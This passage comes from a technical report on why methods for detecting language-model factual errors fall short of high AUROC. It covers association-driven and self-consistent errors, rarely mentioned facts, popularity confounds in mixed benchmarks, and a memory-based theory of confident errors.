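Reaching 0.95 then requires *s* to be at most 10%. If the score can detect hard errors with an AUROC of 0.69, as the last-token probe did for Llama, the limit becomes 1 − 0.31*s*, so 0.95 is reachable with *s* as high as about 16%.

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors, so detection of the other 84% would have to be perfect. The share is higher for well-known people. In the third of popularity groups with the most page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. The last column of the next table uses the 0.93 that the probe achieved on the other errors instead of assuming perfect detection.

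| Share of hard errors | Hard errors at 0.5, others perfect | Hard errors at 0.69, others perfect | Hard errors at 0.69, others at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 16% (all of Llama's errors) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 29% (most popular subjects) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Associated errors account for only part of the loss in AUROC. At a share of 16%, they lower it by about 0.05, while unassociated errors lower it by about 0.06 because there are many more of them. At a share of 29%, associated errors lower it by 0.09 and unassociated errors by 0.05, assuming the probe works equally well on popular subjects.

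The last column is probably too optimistic, since the 0.69 and 0.93 come from two separate probes, each trained for one type of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of the two types, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Token probability needs no training, so the formula applies to it directly and gives an AUROC of 0.80 for Llama with 16% associated errors.

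Xi and colleagues' probe scored 0.948 on TriviaQA. By the same formula, at most about 17% of the wrong answers in that test could have been as hard to detect as Llama's associated errors.

### Planted associations and larger models

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) planted associations in training data to test whether strong associations make errors hard to detect. The resemblance between associated errors and right answers does not prove that they do. The data described 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise the attribute was random.

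The researchers trained small models on texts about some of these people and tried to detect the models' false answers. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but both the token-probability measures and a linear probe got much worse as ρ increased. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Since they changed only the strength of the association, this is good evidence that the stronger association caused the decline.

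The researchers had no such control over real training data, so for SimpleQA they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the entities in the question and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. When this ratio was higher, GPT-5 and three open models stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently.

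Strongly linked answers may also be right more often, so higher confidence in them is not a fault by itself. The drop in detection is more worrying. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as the ratio rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest of five groups. The groups may differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are, but the result makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the two small models that Cheang and colleagues studied.

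### Errors that a model repeats

A simpler way to find errors that are hard to detect is to look for those the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

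| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated | Llama 3.1 8B, varying | Qwen2.5 14B, repeated | Qwen2.5 14B, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.624 | 0.846 | 0.493 | 0.648 |
| P(True) | 0.684 | 0.802 | 0.705 | 0.852 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.522 | 0.923 | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| Probe | 0.792 | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.957 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.847 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.978 |

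As the "Sydney" example suggests, semantic entropy's score falls the furthest. For Qwen2.5 14B it drops below 0.5, which means repeated errors tend to rank above right answers. So 1 − s/2 is not a strict upper limit on the damage, because a hard error that outranks most right answers lowers the score more than one that ranks level with them.

Two of these values exceed 0.95, but only in tests without repeated errors. The probes were also trained on other TriviaQA questions. A probe trained on science questions instead scored 0.917 on Qwen's varying errors and 0.787 on its repeated ones.

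The score in the last row also uses a probe on the hidden states of a second language model as it reads the answer. This helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A better model can therefore be harder to check. Suppose a small model makes 10 repeated and 40 varying errors, and a large one makes 10 of each. If repeated errors look exactly like right answers, the ceiling falls from 0.90 to 0.75, even though the large model makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

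### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer, but it can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer in all six attempts, then asked again with different instructions.

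Even harmless changes to the prompt caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. Models got between 4% and 14% of known facts wrong, depending on the model, question set and instructions.

The researchers counted these errors as confident if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were confident by this definition, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

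That range alone does not establish a separate kind of error, because any imperfect score leaves some errors above the best threshold. If the scores follow the equal bell curves used earlier, an AUROC of 0.80 would leave about 28% of errors above it. Better evidence comes from repeating the test with different prompts, where confident errors seem to recur on certain questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two prompts overlapped by about 26% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

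*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that neither further training nor greater size removes these errors. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as the smaller Gemma 2 9B.

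Simhi and colleagues compared ways of preventing errors and found that probes worked best on confident errors. Methods based on certainty worked well on average but failed much more often on these errors, while the performance of probes dropped only slightly.

### Sorting errors by whether rephrasing helps

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors by a different test: whether the model can give the right answer to the same question in other words. They used questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. After a wrong answer, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, several short instructions and five sampling settings, none of which added any hints. They then gave each question one of three labels:

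- *Semantic illusion*: at least one attempt produces the right answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no attempt is right, but the model admits doubt in at least one.
- *Confabulation*: every attempt is wrong, and the model never admits doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, errors that change from one attempt to the next. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, answers that change can also be confabulations, as long as none of them is right.

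The researchers labeled the questions twice, first with instructions only to answer and then with an added instruction that the model could say "I don't know". They re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving each method only the original question. The table gives the average detection rates of the seven methods that estimate uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
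|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Detected | 66% | 64% | 77% |
| Share of errors, with "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Detected | 50% | 64% | 69% |

In both cases, the methods flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged the two types of confident error. When the model was invited to admit doubt, the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. A detector can therefore score well overall by finding many cases in which the model would have admitted doubt if asked.

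The invitation reduced confabulations from 36% of errors to 4%. The model could therefore express some doubt on most of the questions it could never answer correctly. But a single "I don't know" among many attempts was enough to change a question's label, so this does not mean that the model would reliably respond this way.

These detection rates can't be compared with the AUROC values in the earlier tables. They don't account for how often a method flags right answers, so a method that flagged every answer would detect 100% of errors. The detection rate for each of the seven methods also varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the differences between the averages are uncertain.

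The semantic illusion label is weaker evidence of knowledge than the six correct answers in a row that Simhi and colleagues required, because a model given so many attempts may produce the right answer by luck. For the typical semantic illusion, Llama gave the right answer to only 13% of the paraphrases and Gemma to 17%, and for some the rate was presumably even lower.

### Where the two schemes agree and differ

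Cheang et al. and Kim et al. agree that a single score for all errors can hide poor performance on confident errors. The error categories they found easiest probably overlap too. When models made unassociated errors, they spread probability over many possible answers, and a model that does this seems more likely to say "I don't know" when invited to.

The harder categories sort errors by different tests. One blocks attention to find where a wrong answer came from, and the other rephrases the question to see whether the model can produce the right answer. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is an associated error by the first test. By the second, it is a semantic illusion if the model answers "Honolulu" to some other wording, and a confabulation if it answers "Chicago" to every wording. "Portland" for Brenda Johnston is an unassociated error by the first test, and also a confabulation by the second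 if the model always names a wrong city without admitting doubt.

The two papers' conclusions about hidden states are also compatible, although they seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on hidden states detected confabulations better than other uncertainty methods did, though this finding rests on only four methods. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states are not enough for reliable detection. In their tests, the last-token probe was also the best signal for associated errors, but it scored only 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

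## Rarely mentioned facts

Many wrong answers concern subjects the model learned very little about. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, about five in six wrong answers hardly depended on the subject's name. One example is the answer "Portland" for the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston.

AUROC is higher when a test mixes famous and obscure subjects, because a score can separate right answers from wrong ones just by tracking how famous the subject is. When all the subjects are obscure, that clue mostly disappears, and AUROC ranges from chance to about 0.9.

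### How researchers measure rarity

Some subjects fill millions of web pages and most get only a few mentions. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe this as a steep power law, with most knowledge in the long tail of infrequent items. Ideally, researchers would count how many training documents state a given fact. But many companies keep their training data secret, and software can't easily tell whether a document states a fact or only mentions the people and places involved. Researchers therefore use substitutes:

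- the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer
- monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, as in PopQA
- the number of language editions of Wikipedia that cover the subject
- the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata

Papers also define the long tail differently, so a subject that is "rare" in one may be fairly well known by the standards of another. Zhang and colleagues include people with fewer than 10,000 page views a month. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the lowest group is entities with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, which make up 62% of the sample.

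### Early evidence

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in the training data of several open models mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

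The counts are rough. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many matching documents in the first run. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on the documents themselves.

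*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al.) found that larger models improved mainly on PopQA questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. For GPT-3, the correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and a right answer was roughly 0.4. Popularity can therefore help predict whether an answer will be right before the model answers.

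Some of the language models' right answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses. Models did well when asked for such a subject's country, perhaps because a name often suggests a nationality. When asked for a color, they often answered "red".

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

These results suggested that models fail on rare facts because they never stored them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the main problem for recent models is recall. They tested 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

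Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the opening of a Wikipedia article that contained the fact, cut off just before the answer. One passage describes how three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with a bassist, and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second version of each passage ends with a direct question instead of an unfinished sentence. The model gave eight responses to each version, and the researchers counted the fact as *encoded* if more than half of the gradable responses to either version were right.

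The test for counting a fact as *known* was stricter. The model answered four questions without the article, and more than half of its responses to each had to be right. Two direct questions asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions gave the bassist and asked for the band. The researchers ran the questions both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers.

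| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 2% |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts tested despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Small models more often failed because they had not encoded the fact.

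Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. For many models, this gap was more than 25 percentage points.

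Multiplying the two rates shows that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly on about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the gap would still be about 21 points.

Thinking before answering closed part of the gap. Models trained to do this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Thinking helped with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions required no chain of reasoning, so the researchers conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

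### What "encoded" does and does not show

A model passes the encoding test if it produces the answer when given a passage of about 100 words that leads up to it. The passage may help the model guess. The researchers used another language model to remove guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B passed on only 14% of the rest, so most of them can't be easy to guess. A stronger model might still infer more from the same passage.

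The two definitions also exaggerate the difference between storing facts and recalling them. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would appear to encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though all the tests were equally hard. If the chance were 95% for popular facts and 88% for rare ones, the model would appear to encode nearly equal shares of each (99.8% and 98.6%), but to know 81% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones.

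Encoding can't be only luck on an easier test. If it were, thinking would help about equally with encoded and unencoded facts, but it helped far more with the encoded ones. Encoding rates for the strongest models also stayed high when nearly every response had to be right. So the recall problem is probably real, but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Even the rare facts in this test come from Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent subjects. A model that has encoded 94.5% of these facts may have encoded a much smaller share of the facts about people with no Wikipedia page.

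### Recognizing an answer the model cannot produce

Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple choice. When models had to produce the answer, nearly all did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. When models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them, so a model may be able to pick an answer from a list even when it can't produce it.

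If a model recognizes the right answer when it sees it, comparing that answer with the wrong one it gave could expose the mistake. But the right answer has to be among those compared. DINCO lowers a model's confidence when the model also rates competing answers highly, but it takes those competitors from the model itself, and a model that can't recall the right answer will seldom include it. With P(True), the model may see a single answer and no alternative, which is a harder test than choosing from four options.

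A model may also choose the right option more from familiarity than from knowledge. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) groups multiple-choice results by how popular the chosen option was. Accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in all three groups. When the right choice was "none of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. An accuracy of 3% is far below chance, so the popular options were probably wrong by design, and ordinary tests would show a smaller effect. Still, picking the right name is weak evidence of knowledge if the other options are less familiar.

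### Why a mixed test makes detection look easy

Suppose half of a test's questions are about popular subjects and half are about obscure ones, and a model gets 90% of the popular half and 10% of the obscure half right. A score that gives 1 to every answer about a popular subject and 0 to every answer about an obscure one depends only on the subject's popularity, not on what the answer says.

Of the right answers, 90% are about popular subjects, and of the wrong answers, 90% are about obscure ones. A randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one then fall into one of four combinations:

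| Right answer is about | Wrong answer is about | Share of pairs | Points per pair | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a popular subject | an obscure subject | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| a popular subject | a popular subject | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ | 0.045 |
| an obscure subject | an obscure subject | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ | 0.045 |
| an obscure subject | a popular subject | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

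The total is 0.90, although the score is no better than chance within either group. For two groups of equal size, with accuracy p on popular subjects and q on obscure ones, the general formula is

AUROC = ½ + ½ × [p / (p + q) − (1 − p) / (2 − p − q)]

If a model answers equal numbers of questions about popular and rare subjects, and gets a fraction p of the popular ones and q of the rare ones right, then popular subjects account for p / (p + q) of its right answers and (1 − p) / (2 − p − q) of its wrong ones. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro knew 84% of popular facts and 60% of rare ones. At those rates, using popularity alone to separate right answers from wrong ones gives an AUROC of only about 0.65. Popularity becomes less useful for this as models improve on rare facts.

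A real score usually has some ability within each group as well. Suppose it still ranks every popular subject above every obscure one, and has an AUROC of w within each group. In the 90% and 10% example,

AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18w

Reaching an AUROC of 0.95 then requires a w of only 0.78, so a published AUROC of 0.95 on such a test could come from a score that is mediocre within both groups.

Models have access to information about how rare a name is. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that six open models assigned to the names of various entities, and the models generally assigned lower probabilities to rare names.

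However, confidence scores don't always reflect rarity well. Kale's test included PopQA, yet verbalized confidence scored no more than 0.71 for any model. To show what a confidence score adds beyond popularity, researchers could report its AUROC at each level of popularity, or compare it with a baseline that uses only page views.

### Results on rare subjects alone

The most detailed results on rarely mentioned facts come from medicine. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients, such as seizures or short stature. The models listed up to five possible diseases and stated their confidence in each. The researchers called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people in a million, and less rare otherwise. The table counts a case as right only if the model listed the confirmed disease first.

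| Model | Right, less rare diseases | Right, ultra-rare diseases | AUROC of verbalized confidence, ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.5% | 1.7% | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.5% | 4.2% | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 0.905 |

The three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters had similarly low accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, but the AUROC for telling their right answers from their wrong ones ranged from chance (0.5) to 0.905. Low accuracy therefore doesn't always make the two hard to tell apart.

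For the 32B model, token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases but only 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong answers tended to get higher token probabilities than right ones. One possible reason is that the names of well-known diseases were easier for the model to produce, so it gave them when the patient had an obscure one, but the researchers did not test this.

These AUROC values are based on few right answers. The 32B model had about 39 on ultra-rare diseases, so its AUROC of 0.905 has a rough 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.95. The 7B model had about 16, so its interval is about 0.42 to 0.71. The true uncertainty is larger because many patients share a disease.

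The task also differs from plain recall because a model has to weigh several findings at once. And many documents may mention a disease that few people have. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a disease's rarity from the effect of how often it is written about by comparing diseases with similar numbers of published cases. The accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases hardly shrank, but one of their two comparisons had only 13 pairs of diseases.

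Lucky guesses are one reason to expect lower scores on rare subjects. If a share *g* of the right answers are guesses that look just like wrong answers, then by the same reasoning as for hard errors, AUROC can't exceed 1 − *g*/2. If half of the right answers are guesses, the maximum is 0.75. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, found signs of such guessing when they asked GPT-3.5 for the birthplaces of basketball players. Its wrong answers repeated a small set of cities, typically much better known than the true birthplaces, and a model that keeps naming big cities will sometimes be right by chance.

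Their results also suggest that how often the subject and the model's answer appear together is a better clue than the subject's fame. When GPT-3.5 named the right director of a film, the film and the director typically appeared together in 9 Wikipedia articles. When it named the wrong one, the film typically appeared with that person in 2 articles and with its true director in 5. Across six models and three sets of questions, adding such popularity data to the confidence score lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. This mainly improves calibration, and Ni and colleagues do not report an AUROC. The counts also come from Wikipedia rather than from the model, although the models' own estimates of popularity worked reasonably well.

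A language model can be confident in a wrong answer even when the subject is obscure. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. It counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Out of about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, the base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the instruction-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. On PopQA, these confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month, which is a very wide range. Confident errors were only about 5% to 16% of all the errors that the instruction-trained models made, but they show that further training can weaken the link between an unfamiliar subject and low confidence.

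Other results show little effect of popularity. SpanUQ's AUROC was only 0.016 lower for little-known people than for famous ones, though SpanUQ predicts self-contradiction rather than truth. In *Beyond Questions*, between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's output was correct at every level of popularity.

### How much of the shortfall rarity explains

In the half-popular, half-obscure example, the popularity score falls 0.10 short of a perfect AUROC. Pairs in which both answers are about obscure subjects account for 0.045 of this, and pairs with a wrong answer about a popular subject account for the other 0.055. Ranking the obscure answers perfectly among themselves would therefore raise the AUROC only to 0.945. Getting past 0.95 also requires catching errors about popular subjects, where strong but misleading associations cause a larger share of the mistakes.

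Rarity matters more when nearly every question is obscure, because differences in how famous the subjects are then do little to help a score separate right answers from wrong ones. This may be part of the reason that Xi and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-14B scored 0.948 on TriviaQA but 0.705 on SimpleQA Verified. SimpleQA Verified is also harder in other ways, because its questions come from SimpleQA, which OpenAI designed to be difficult.

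Low accuracy causes a separate problem that AUROC doesn't measure. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and a system passes on a share c of its answers, then

accuracy of the answers passed on ≤ p / c

because a score can only select right answers that already exist. The 32B model was right on 4.3% of ultra-rare cases. If a hospital accepted its most confident 10% of answers, at most 43% of them could be right, even with a perfect ranking. In practice, when Jiang and colleagues used the model's own confidence to select 16% of the cases, only 16% of the selected answers were right, despite the AUROC of 0.905.

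The only way to raise this ceiling without accepting fewer answers is to get more answers right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right on 22% of the ultra-rare cases it completed with reasoning, so in principle its top 10% could all be right answers. A conventional program that compares a patient's findings with stored disease profiles did slightly better, at about 26%.

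## How limited memory leads to confident errors

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why a model that has learned little about an obscure subject may give some wrong answers about it exactly the same high score as right ones, instead of giving every answer a low score. This can be the most efficient use of memory when a model has too little to store its facts exactly. Their argument shows how much memory a given AUROC would take under ideal conditions, but it does not put a maximum on AUROC.

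### Facts without a pattern

Guo and Li consider facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as phone numbers. They imagine a huge collection of plausible statements, of which a small, randomly chosen part are facts and the rest count as false. For example, "Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" would be a fact, and the same sentence with another researcher's name would be false. The model sees every fact during training. Its only task is to score each statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact.

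The model never has to guess about a fact it hasn't seen, so any errors come from a lack of memory. One experiment uses 15,145 random 15-letter strings as its facts. There are 26¹⁵ possible strings, so storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits (binary digits) per fact. The mid-sized model in that experiment had room for about 2 bits per fact.

Computer scientists have long used a compact data structure called a Bloom filter to check whether an item is on a list, such as a list of dangerous websites. It never rejects an item that is on the list, but it wrongly accepts a small share of the items that are not.

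A program can save memory by accepting a few wrong items. For example, it could store three facts by searching a long, numbered series of random rules for one that accepts all three. If each rule accepts any given statement with a probability of 1/8, about one rule in 512 (8 × 8 × 8) will accept all three facts. Writing down that rule's number takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ = 512. That is 3 bits per fact, however many false statements there are. The rules themselves take up no space if a fixed formula generates them. However, the chosen rule also accepts one in eight false statements. Accepting only one in 16 would take 4 bits per fact.

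### The minimum memory per fact

A language model can give any score between 0 and 1, while a filter only accepts or rejects. Guo and Li prove how much memory the more general task takes:

minimum bits per fact = KL(F ‖ N) = Σ F(x) log₂(F(x) / N(x))

Here F(x) is the share of facts that get the score x, and N(x) is the share of false statements that get it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average, over all the facts, of the logarithm of F(x)/N(x), which is how many times more common a fact's score is among facts than among false statements.

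If facts and false statements had the same scores, every ratio would be 1 and the memory needed would be 0, but the scores would be useless. Suppose every fact gets 0.9, and so does one false statement in eight. The ratio is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3, so the minimum is 3 bits per fact, as in the search for a rule.

The theorem applies when there are many facts and they make up a tiny share of all plausible statements. It counts only the bits the model uses to store these facts, which may be a small part of what its parameters could hold.

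### Why some errors get the same score as facts

The best way to use limited memory depends on how training penalizes mistakes. Guo and Li use log-loss, a common penalty, which charges −ln x for giving a fact the score x and −ln(1 − x) for giving a false statement that score. They prove that only one solution is then optimal. Every fact gets the same high score. A share *q* of the false statements gets that score too, and all the others get 0. The share depends only on memory:

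q = 2^(−bits per fact)

Giving doubtful statements a middling score such as 0.4 doesn't help if no fact gets that score. The memory formula includes only the scores that facts receive, so scoring a false statement 0.4 adds to the penalty and saves no memory. Scoring it 0 carries no penalty, while giving it the same score as the facts carries a penalty but saves memory. Forgetting some of the facts would also save memory, but log-loss penalizes this heavily, because the penalty for a fact grows without limit as its score approaches 0.

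The shared score can be well calibrated. With 3 bits per fact, *q* is 1/8. If training uses equal numbers of facts and false statements, the best shared score is 8/9, or about 0.89, because eight of every nine statements with that score are facts. The score does not distinguish those eight from the false one.

These errors have the same score as the facts, 0.89, so no threshold can remove them without also rejecting every fact.

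A model trained to make a different trade-off could accept fewer false statements by giving up some facts. If it accepts a share *r* of its facts and a share *q* of false statements, the formula becomes

minimum bits per fact = r log₂(r / q) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r) / (1 − q))

With about 2.3 bits of memory per fact, for example, a model could accept all of its facts and 20% of false statements, or half of its facts and 1% of false statements. To accept no false statements, it would need an amount of memory per fact that grew without limit as the number of plausible statements grew.

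### How much memory an AUROC of 0.95 would take

Guo and Li do not calculate AUROC, but it follows from their solution. A fact outranks a random false statement unless the two have the same score, which happens with probability *q*. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 1 − *q*/2. This is also the highest possible AUROC whenever a fraction *q* of errors look exactly like right answers. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to *q* = 0.1, which takes about 3.3 bits per fact.

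However, a model does not answer questions with random false statements. It tends to choose the candidate with the highest score. Suppose someone asks a question for which the model has stored no answer, and there are 20 plausible candidates. If each has an independent chance *q* of getting the facts' score, then

chance of a confident error = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰

At a *q* of 0.1, the chance of a confident error is about 0.88. The AUROC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong answers to such questions is then only 1 − 0.88/2, or 0.56. Raising it to 0.95 requires cutting the chance to 0.1, which takes about 7.6 bits per fact.

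| Bits per fact | False statements that score like facts | AUROC against random false statements | Chance of a confident error with 20 candidates | AUROC against the model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.88 | 99.7% | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.95 | 88% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.98 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 7.6 | 0.5% | 0.997 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.1% | above 0.999 | 2% | 0.99 |

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds about one bit to the memory needed. For a birthday, with 365 candidates, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 would take about 11.8 bits.

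These numbers depend on several assumptions, the most important of which is that the candidates are independent. If a model accepted either all 20 candidates for a question or none of them, the chance of a confident error would be only *q*, and 3.3 bits would be enough.

The single shared score matters less. It is best for log-loss but not for ranking. Scores chosen to maximize AUROC would spread the facts over a range of high values, with false statements rarer toward the top. By the same memory formula, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 would then take at least 2.9 bits against random false statements and about 7.1 bits with 20 candidates.

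The table also leaves out errors on questions whose answers the model has stored. A false candidate can tie with the right answer's score, and if the model broke ties at random, it would choose the right answer only 44% of the time at 3.3 bits per fact. These wrong answers would have the same score as the right ones, which would lower the AUROC even further.

Finally, questions with a stored answer must be rare. Suppose instead that the model has stored answers to a quarter of all the questions anyone might ask. Picking out one of 20 candidate answers would take 4.3 bits per fact, and recording which questions have a stored answer would take another 3.2. With a total of about 7.6 bits per fact, the model could keep an exact record, and the AUROC would be 1.

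### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

To test the prediction, Guo and Li trained three tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to separate the 15,145 random strings from newly generated ones. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Many false strings got scores near 0, but a visible share scored as high as the facts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the models reached.

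The match was not perfect. When training put little weight on recognizing facts, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at one or two values. Putting more weight on recognizing facts, however, can make a model accept more falsehoods. In one comparison, where facts made up 0.3% of all possible strings, making facts count four times as much as false strings lowered the memory per fact from 1.8 to 1.6 bits. In an ideal solution, that drop would raise the share of false strings that score like facts from about 29% to about a third.

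Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. They trained only a small add-on of 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. The false ISBNs started with four digits from a real one and had a valid check digit, so they looked genuine. In other runs, the facts were random 13-digit numbers. Across all 12 runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between ISBNs and random numbers. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

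In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact. In the ideal solution, that is just enough for an AUROC of 0.95 against random false ISBNs, but less than half of what the example with 20 candidates requires.

This is good evidence that the theory describes how models recognize items on a list they have memorized. It is weaker evidence about factual recall, because these models judged single statements rather than answering questions.

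### Patterns and larger memory budgets

Most real facts have some pattern. A person's name may hint at a nationality, which lets a model rule out many birthplaces without storing anything about that person. If such hints reduced the 20 candidates to four, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 would take about 5.3 bits per fact instead of 7.6. The ISBN experiment could not measure this benefit, because the false ISBNs followed most of the same patterns as the real ones. Patterns can also mislead a model, as when Obama's strong link to Chicago suggests the wrong birthplace.

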